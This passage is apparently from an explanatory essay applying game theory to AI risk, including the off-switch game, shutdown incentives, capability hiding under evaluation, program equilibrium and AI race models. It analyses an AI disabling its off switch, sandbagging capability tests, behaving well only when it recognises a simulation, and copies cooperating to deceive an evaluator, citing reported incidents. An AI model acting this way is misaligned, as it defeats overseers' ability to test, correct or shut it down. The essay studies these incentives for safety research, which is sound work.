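which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit depends on how confident the AI system is:

| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Waiting is better if e is below |
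|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

With equal stakes on both sides, the system waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the system is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the system than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the system is certain of U, it has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who are not fully rational, with limited powers of discrimination, and similarly concludes that an AI system will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

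Sometimes the system should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. To model milder failings, they assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The human lets the system act with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/k)),

where a larger k means a less reliable human. With k = 5, the human errs 12 percent of the time when U is +10 or −10, and 45 percent of the time when it is +1 or −1. If the system's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

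(variance of U) × (responsiveness) − |mean of U| × (probability that the human overrules the system).

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human's probability of letting the system act rises with U. The first term is the benefit from people being more likely to stop bad actions than good ones. The second is the loss from waiting if the human pressed the switch at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system with more doubt than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human, and that the loss is steeper when the system has more actions to choose from. This is a reason not to make AI systems as uncertain as possible, although the formula might be read as support for doing so.

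### Objections to the off-switch result

The most important assumption is that the AI system wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the system also gets a private benefit b whenever the action goes ahead. In the first example, acting at once is then worth 2 + b, and waiting for a reliable human is worth 6 + 0.6b. The system waits only if b is below 10, or below about 4.5 if the human errs 20 percent of the time. It doesn't need to be perfectly aligned, but a system with a large enough stake of its own will disable the switch however reliable the human is. The off-switch game is therefore a poor model of the misaligned systems in Salib and Goldstein's argument, which put their own goals first.

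In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even an AI system that wants only what humans want might not defer to them. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking.

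People can give misleading answers because they are lying or deceiving themselves, or because a noisy line garbles their words. Such errors don't necessarily become rarer as the stakes rise, so they don't fit the reassuring error model above. Developers can't solve the problem by building an AI system that ignores the possibility of misleading answers, because it would then understand people badly.

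One reply is that a well-informed system should sometimes overrule an unreliable human, as in the case of the toddler. Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally by its own standards. But the off-switch game was attractive because the system would defer even if developers didn't specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the system's initial probabilities, developers have to get those right, which is presumably just as hard. This objection seems decisive against any claim that deference is guaranteed, though such systems might still defer in most ordinary cases.

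Neth also questions whether AI systems would value learning what humans want. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers the expected payoff of a player who maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An AI system designed to give special weight to worst cases may sometimes prefer not to receive such information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic system could not be certain of doing it. Even a system that values information may not defer to humans. If Alice's answers mislead Rob 2 percent of the time, Rob could hear her refusal and still book the hotel.

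A perfectly rational human can also seem unreliable to an AI system if each of them sees things the other does not. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this case and find that it gives the system new reasons to disable the switch. More communication never lowers the payoff the two sides can expect, but limited communication can make the system defer less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the system might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

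Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, supposes that a designer wants an AI system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that systems meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. The off-switch game shows one set of beliefs and goals that would remove the incentive to resist shutdown, but not how to train a system to have them.

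### Hiding capability

In the off-switch game, the AI system is unsure about the human. Mohseni considers the opposite case, in which humans don't know how capable or how well aligned a system is and have to rely on tests. Mohseni's game uses these quantities, with values chosen here for illustration:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Probability that the system is highly capable | 0.2 |
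| π | Probability that it is misaligned, whatever its capability | 0.2 |
| η | Probability that an evaluation detects hidden capability | 0.6 |
| ζ | Cost to the system of hiding its capability | 1 |
| V | Benefit to the system if humans continue | 10 |
| M | Human payoff from continuing with a low-capability system | 5 |
| A | Human payoff from continuing with an aligned, highly capable system | 10 |
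| B | Human payoff from continuing with a misaligned, highly capable system | −100 |

A highly capable system first decides whether to show or hide its capability. Humans see the test result and either continue or halt, and halting gives everyone a payoff of 0, apart from any loss from hiding. An aligned system also gives some weight to the human payoff. Three inequalities determine the outcome.

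First, humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable:

(1 − π)A + πB < 0.

In the example, the left side is 8 − 20 = −12.

Second, hiding is worth its cost:

ζ < (1 − η)V.

Here 1 is less than 4.

Third, highly capable systems are rare enough that humans continue when a test shows low capability:

μ ≤ M / (M + (1 − η)|(1 − π)A + πB|).

The right side is 5/9.8, or about 0.51, and μ is only 0.2.

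Mohseni proves that, under these conditions, all highly capable systems hide their capability in every pure-strategy perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each side plays a best response to its beliefs at every stage and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. A misaligned system gets a payoff of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 by hiding and 0 by being open. An aligned system gains even more from hiding, because it knows humans would benefit from continuing.

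The evaluators therefore cannot use the test to tell which of the highly capable systems are misaligned. Among the systems they catch hiding their capability, 20 percent are misaligned, the same share as before the test. About 9 percent of the systems that appear weak are highly capable. Humans get an average payoff of 3.04, compared with 4 if every system were open about its capability.

The model assumes that hiding lowers an aligned system's payoff by no more than it lowers a misaligned one's. But developers might train aligned systems to be so honest that they never hide. With the numbers above, humans would still halt every system that appeared highly capable, because the ones they caught hiding would all be misaligned. They would therefore halt all the aligned systems but miss 40 percent of the misaligned ones. The average human payoff would fall to 2.4.

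Better detection would stop misaligned systems from hiding once η exceeded 0.9. Safeguards could instead change the first inequality. If they limited the damage from a misaligned system to 30, a system known to be highly capable would be worth 8 − 6 = 2 to humans. Humans would let it continue, and no system would have a reason to hide. Mohseni recommends not basing a decision to halt on capability alone, and cites research in which language models could be made to underperform deliberately on capability tests. That research shows hiding is feasible, but not that systems would choose it for the reasons in the model.

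### Moves that humans have not thought of

Harsanyi's method requires the modeller to list every type and every move. People can assign a probability to an attack they have imagined, but not to one they have never thought of. Game theorists call this failure to conceive of a move unawareness, and distinguish it from uncertainty about whether a player will make a known move. The developers of the boat-racing system mentioned earlier were probably unaware that it could score by going in circles.

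Suppose humans think they are in the assurance game, but the AI system has a third move that they have not conceived of. The first number in each cell is the AI system's payoff:

| | Humans restrain themselves | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **AI attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **AI uses the unforeseen move** | 4, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

In the full game, the unforeseen third move is always better for the AI system than restraint. Humans who knew this would attack, and the system's best response would be to attack too, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. But humans see only the first two rows, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If they choose restraint, the system uses the third move and gets 4, and humans get 0. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either version of the game.

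Several theorists have extended game theory to such cases. Yossi Feinberg describes a game by how each player sees it, how each player thinks the others see it, and so on. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo replace Nash equilibrium with a generalized version in which a player has a separate strategy for each game it might believe it is playing. Within its game, each strategy must be a best response to what the player thinks the others will do, given the games they have in mind. In one generalized equilibrium of the example, humans show restraint, the AI system as they imagine it also shows restraint, and the actual system makes the unforeseen move.

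Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have doubts about using equilibrium here. A surprise changes what players are aware of, so the players cannot have learned to play an equilibrium from earlier rounds of the same game. The three researchers instead use rationalizability, which allows any strategy that is a best response to some reasonable belief about the other players. This is easier to justify but predicts less. In the example, it rules out restraint by the AI system but leaves both human moves open.

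These theories help an outside observer who can see the whole game. They don't help the unaware side to plan, because humans who could write down the third row would no longer be unaware of it. People can still suspect that they have missed something, and Halpern and Rêgo allow for this with a placeholder move whose consequences the player has to guess. Suppose humans think there is a probability u that the AI system has and will use some decisive unknown move, with the human payoffs in the third row, and that it will otherwise restrain itself. Humans should then restrain themselves only if

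3(1 − u) > 2(1 − u) + u,

which means that u must be below one half. The arithmetic is easy, but nothing in the theory says how large u is, or whether attacking would protect humans from a move they cannot describe.

### When the human can predict the machine

Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, examines a case in which the human has the better information. Ismail argues that an AI system counts as general only if it is superhuman in all games, including those without a clear winner and loser. The main theorem is that four assumptions cannot all be true:

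- Superhuman Machine: the machine outperforms humans in every such game.
- Machine Strategy: the human has access to the machine's strategy.
- Rationality: the human plays a best response to it.
- Strategic Unpredictability: the machine cannot predict the human's strategy in the same way.

An earlier version, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), uses a long centipede game in its proof. Two players take turns to stop or continue. Suppose a player who stops at the first move gets 4 and the other gets 1, and both amounts double each time someone continues. A player who reasons backward from the last move, as in a repeated game with a known last round, will stop at once, and the first player does so in every Nash equilibrium.

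The machine is not superhuman at this game if the human knows its plan. If it plans to stop at the sixth move, the human stops at the fifth and gets 64, while the machine gets 16. Whenever the machine plans to continue for a while, the human can likewise stop one move before it does. The machine can avoid this by always stopping at its first opportunity. Each player then gets a total of 5 over two games, one in each role. But people in experiments usually continue for several moves and earn far more than that, so the machine would do worse than ordinary people do with each other.

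Ismail's theorem does not show that superhuman AI is impossible, since dropping any one of the assumptions removes the contradiction. The result might not apply to a machine that kept its strategy secret or learned to predict its opponent. The theorem also defines success by comparing the two players' payoffs, which has little to do with safety, since a machine that scored badly in the centipede game might still win a war. Access to the machine's strategy protects the human in the proof, and humans would have that access only if they could inspect the machine and understand what they found.

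## Modelling AI systems that can be inspected, copied or simulated

A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed fixed. Holding the other choices fixed is usually reasonable for people who choose separately. It is less reasonable if the other side can read a player's plan, can simulate the player, or is a copy running the same computation, because the other side's choice may then change as well. In Ismail's centipede game, for instance, if the machine planned to stop later, the human would also stop later. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that game theorists developed Nash equilibrium without mutual transparency in mind, so it may be less relevant to AI agents that can read each other's source code.

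### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program can read the other's code before it picks a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, writers on this subject call restraint "cooperate" and attack "defect". Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

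Tennenholtz's program compares the two files. It cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. Here is how this copy test does against two simpler programs:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Always defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy test** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the copy test, each gets 3. If one player submitted any other program, the copy test would defect and that player would get at most 1. So the pair of copy tests is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Defecting is still the dominant move in the prisoner's dilemma itself, but a player can't switch to it without changing the program that the other player's program reads.

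The equilibrium is brittle. If two programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, one extra space in the code makes them defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives another example in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026). One programmer tells a program to cooperate if the files are equal and otherwise defect, while another tells it to defect if they differ and otherwise cooperate. The instructions mean the same thing, but their text differs, so both programs defect and each player gets a payoff of 1. Developers who work separately would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

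Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. With a small probability ε it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally, and every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

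Against this program, a player who always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. Cooperating gets 3, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3. With ε = 0.05, a defector gets 1.15 on average. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower, since the chain has about 1/ε simulations on average, or 20 when ε = 0.05. With three players, the number of simulations can grow rapidly. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if each program simulates both others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at each level.

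### Programs that prove things about each other

Another kind of program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, the result in logic that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

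Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so cooperate. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' definitions, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that they still cooperate if they search only for proofs up to some length, provided the limit is large enough.

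Small differences in design matter a lot here. On AXRP, Oesterheld explains that the argument works just as well with the two moves swapped. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, both will defect.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that the simulating program and several proof-searching programs cooperate with each other, and that any pair of them is an equilibrium when ε is small enough. Developers therefore don't have to agree on which of these programs to use. The copy test defects against all of them, and they defect against it.

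These methods are much harder to apply to a large neural network than to a short program. On the podcast, Oesterheld wonders which programs one can prove things about in practice. Daniel Filan, the host, suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs, though neither claims to know that Löb's theorem carries over to beliefs. Simulating the other program requires less understanding of how it works, but it does require a copy that can be run.

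### When the code is only partly visible

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends program games to partial transparency. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. The game is the same as Tennenholtz's if the belief always identifies the right program, and the same as the original prisoner's dilemma if the belief doesn't change with what the opponent submits.

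A program's belief about its opponent can deter defection only if that belief would change when the opponent switched to defecting. If a program learns only that its opponent comes from the same company, it cannot tell a cooperator from a defector. It therefore responds to both in the same way, which cannot deter anyone at that company from submitting a defector.

An imperfect copy test can be enough to deter defection. Suppose the test detects a defector with probability d and otherwise classifies it as a copy. The defector then gets 4(1 − d) + d on average, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if d is at least one third. But if a lone defection were worth 30 instead of 4, d would have to be above 93 percent. Deterring defection therefore requires much more reliable inspection in a decisive conflict, where victory is worth far more than a round of peace, than in everyday dealings.

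Duclaux and colleagues also ran computational experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. Greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when programs spread through a population according to their payoffs, a process close to Nash's mass-action interpretation. This is some evidence that cooperation can arise without anyone choosing the equilibrium, but the experiments covered only one game and a small set of programs.

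### Paying to simulate the other side

In the games above, both players can inspect each other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage them. If the system cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told it to steal all $150,000.

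For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and find out what it will do. She then trusts it only if it cooperates. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

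Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. With simulation, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble's system defects 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Alice has no reason to change because simulation saves her 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, which is what it costs. Bobble has no reason to change because defection brings a 1/6 chance of $150,000, worth $25,000 on average, the same as cooperation. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

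If simulation cost $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, but the AI system would defect less often, only 1 percent of the time. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating, also remains.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated side, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides if it takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can hurt both. Suppose two people could each earn 100 from a startup, and one of them would keep the profits behind a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first would refuse to start the company. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the side that simulates can benefit.

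The result also requires that the AI system cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction, or at least cannot act on the difference. Suppose Bobble plans to defect but recognizes a simulation with probability s and behaves well when it does. Even if Alice always simulated, defection would give Bobble an expected payoff of 150s, compared with 25 for cooperation. The cooperative equilibrium therefore disappears once s is above one in six. Kovařík and colleagues expect the requirement to become harder to meet as AI systems become more capable. They add that the other side might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it.

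### Committing first

If Alice could simulate Bobble without using any resources, and always did, Bobble would in effect move first, knowing that she would see its choice and respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied it in 1934. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader (here Bobble) commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given that the follower will see that strategy and play a best response.

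The value of leading depends on the game. In the assurance game from the first section, a leader who commits to restraint makes restraint the follower's best response, and both get 3. In chicken, a leader who commits to attack gets 3, and the follower yields and gets 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to a fixed move doesn't help, because the follower's best response is to attack either way. But if the leader can make a conditional commitment to copy the follower's move, the follower's best response is restraint.

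An AI system can benefit from being open to inspection. If it verifiably never yields, it can force people who inspect it to concede, when they might have stood firm had they not looked. Kovařík and colleagues note that in the game of chicken, if simulation is subsidized so that one side always simulates the other, there is no longer an equilibrium in which the simulated side yields.

Both sides may then hurry to commit first. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a commitment race and compares it to two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels. If both do so before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Clifton doubts that transparency always helps. It may let a country catch its rival building a doomsday device, but it also gives drivers more reason to throw out their steering wheels, because the other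 driver can see them do it.

### What an exact copy should do

Suppose two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. Neither can read or simulate the other, but each knows that the other is an exact copy in the same situation. Decision theorists disagree about what a rational copy would do.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice would cause. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each should treat the other's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff is 1 + 3q for defecting and 3q for cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

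In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that players who know they are equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, and so should choose as if for everyone. He called this superrationality. Evidential decision theory can lead to a similar conclusion, because an agent following it treats its own choice as evidence about the outcome and picks the action with the best expected outcome given that evidence. If a copy thinks the other will match its choice with probability r, whichever move it makes, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 4(1 − r). Cooperating is better if r is above 2/3, and for exact copies r is close to 1.

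The best argument for the causal view is that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Suppose a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that a person lacked the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. On this view, a copy that cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the other copy will cooperate makes the same mistake as a person who gives up smoking to avoid the cancer. Whatever the other copy does, the cooperator would have done better by defecting.

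Supporters of cooperation reply that two copies that reason causally reliably get 1 each, while two that choose as if for both get 3 each. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to explain why copies should cooperate while still recommending smoking in the gene example. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 must show the same answer even though neither affects the other. Likewise, if the copies run the same calculation, one cannot cooperate while the other defects, so it makes no sense for either to treat the other's choice as fixed. The smoker can treat the gene as fixed because it does not run the smoker's decision procedure.

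The causal theorist can answer that the copies that get 3 are lucky to face opponents that cooperate, and that each would have got 4 by defecting. The two camps therefore disagree about what "would have" means when two choices come from the same computation, and the payoffs can't settle this. But both would advise someone who programs both copies in advance to make them cooperate, because that person causes both choices. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) similarly analyses such situations from the standpoint of the principals who design the agents.

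Superrational players can also reach outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, such as mutual cooperation between copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in program equilibrium, no program detects and punishes deviations. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational reasoning to games in which the players' positions differ. It assumes that players would have predicted each other correctly whatever they had chosen, whereas program equilibrium requires only that the submitted programs can read each other.

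It is hard to tell how strongly the choices of two copies of a real AI system depend on each other. Copies often have different instructions and information, and a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of dependence. If two systems each cooperate 5 percent of the time, independently, they will make the same choice in 90.5 percent of rounds, even though knowing that one cooperated does not help predict what the other will do.

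The answer also matters for safety. In the example from the section on choosing players, two copies each get 3 if both attack, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. A copy that reasons causally attacks only if it thinks the other will attack with probability above one quarter. A copy that thinks the other will match its choice with probability r expects 3r from attacking and r from waiting, so it attacks whenever r is above zero. If copies reason in this second way, preventing them from communicating would not stop them from attacking.

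AI agents may sometimes act against their individual interests to benefit a group. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports on incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Agents that shared the goal of beating the evaluation would have a reason to do this under any decision theory, but it would be puzzling if each agent valued only its own run.

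### People can read machines better than machines can read governments

Developers can run an AI system thousands of times, examine its internal workings and test copies of it. They cannot do this with a person or a government. On AXRP, Oesterheld points out that institutions are still partly transparent, since they have constitutions, published laws and policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. Legal contracts also resemble conditional programs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes them as agreements in which each party's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other's commitment to do the same.

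A constitution doesn't determine what a government will do in a crisis, and the government can change the law. Contracts depend on courts that might not survive a war. An AI system might predict people fairly well, but its predictions don't bind them. Program equilibrium therefore fits dealings between AI systems, or between companies that delegate decisions to them, better than it fits relations between AI systems and humans.

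The effect of one-way inspection depends on which side is tempted to attack. In the assurance game, it can be enough for mutual restraint. If humans can see that an AI system has committed itself to restraint, their best response is restraint, and the system can foresee this.

Letting humans inspect the AI system achieves nothing in Salib and Goldstein's state of nature, because humans would attack even if they could see that the system would leave them alone. A system that understood this would have no reason to commit itself to peace. The AI system lacks a way to check what humans will do. Better tools for inspecting AI systems do not provide one, and they may make it easier for humans to attack.

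Even between AI systems, the code that one side reads may not control what the other side does. Clifton imagines two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can verify that the other's program outputs "cooperate", but not that this output controls the other robot's finger.

### Is it all still Nash equilibrium?

Defenders of the standard theory can argue that these models don't refute it. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Alice's game is the original trust game with one extra move. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game in which one side moves first. In each case, players still ask what would happen if they alone changed strategy, but they hold the other side's program or plan fixed rather than the move it leads to.

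This defence is correct, and it is a useful reminder to write down who can observe what before looking for equilibria. Its serious drawback is that program games can have a wide range of equilibrium payoffs. Tennenholtz proves that a program game played only once can produce the same range that the folk theorem allows for patient players in a repeated game.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, one player could cooperate always and the other only 60 percent of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. The programs enforce this arrangement by defecting if either player submits anything else. The second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time, because the first would still get 1, the same as from mutual defection. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. We can therefore predict little about whether two AI systems will cooperate, or on what terms, from knowing that they can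 read each other's code.

Researchers narrow the set of candidate programs by looking for ones that don't depend on exact wording and that work with many kinds of opponent. Oesterheld concedes on the podcast that nobody has formalised this robustness as a solution concept comparable to Nash equilibrium. He says a game theorist who saw his and his colleagues' work at a conference found this strange. If two developers choose robust programs that require different divisions of the gains, their systems may still conflict.

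The defence also leaves the dispute about copies unsettled. If one developer chooses the program for both copies, the larger game has a single player, who will make them cooperate. If each copy is a player that chooses for itself, they still face the prisoner's dilemma and both defect. The larger game shows what follows from each description, but the modeller still has to decide which one fits a system that runs in two places at once.

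## Modelling a race between developers or states

In a race game, the players are the companies or countries that build advanced AI. The AI system has no moves or payoffs of its own and enters the model only as a prize for the first to finish and a risk that grows when the players hurry. Each player chooses between speed and safety. The winner gains the most, but a system built in haste may harm everyone, including rivals who took every precaution.

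Commentators often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this view in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is riskier and less rewarding than its supporters think, and that it makes the rival more likely to race too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race between countries a "trust dilemma", which is an assurance game in the terms used here. Much of the dispute is over whether a player would still want to race if its rival had stopped.

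### The first race model

Formal work on the subject began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

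A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives

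risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

if μ is below en, and zero otherwise. The risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as μ grows, because a large μ means that talent decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore gamble and strong teams are careful. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team counts. Call it Δ. The leader cannot choose a safety level above Δ/e, because the second team would then gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. These are the resulting risks of disaster for a few cases:

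| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on enmity and on μ. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very rare as μ grows. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety if the second team is close behind.

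Extra teams usually add to the danger. But with e = 0.5, μ = 6 and private information, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because the best team is less likely to be a weak one.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers who publish test scores for each new model are no longer in that position. The 2013 result also covers only how information affects corner-cutting on safety. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about its other effects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's progress, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem because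 it leads companies to neglect safety. The 2013 model supports Brundage on corner-cutting, but it doesn't include the possibility of a war started by mistake, so it cannot refute Kreps.

### RAND's two worlds

In the 2013 model, a disaster is exactly as bad as the worst a rival can do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), allows a disaster to be arbitrarily bad. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), and exactly one gets there first. The report defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

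The country that wins the race gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

Acceleration is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) in extra chances of winning. Against a rival at the baseline pace, it is the better choice only if this gain exceeds c. Against a rival that accelerates, it is always the better choice, since both countries pay c anyway. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16:

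| Cost (c) | Accelerate alone | Both baseline | Both accelerate | Baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | Assurance game |
| 160 | −84 | 60 | −100 | −116 | Assurance game |

The report therefore describes a prisoner's dilemma only for moderate risks, despite its title. Above the threshold, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is greater than the gain divided by c. That ratio is 80 percent when c is 20 and 10 percent when c is 160. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a shared view of the risks and a way to verify each other's conduct.

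*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar arithmetic. If a catastrophe would hurt all players equally, the harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so even an existential risk deters no one from racing. In RAND's game the harm cancels in the same way, but only when the other country is accelerating. The pessimistic result therefore depends on assuming that the race is already under way and that the players cannot all hold back.

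If the cost falls on whoever caused it, it no longer cancels out, so *Strategic Preemption* recommends private liability. In RAND's game, a guaranteed penalty of more than 16 for accelerating would make keeping to the baseline pace the dominant strategy. A court could not collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe, so it would have to apply in advance.

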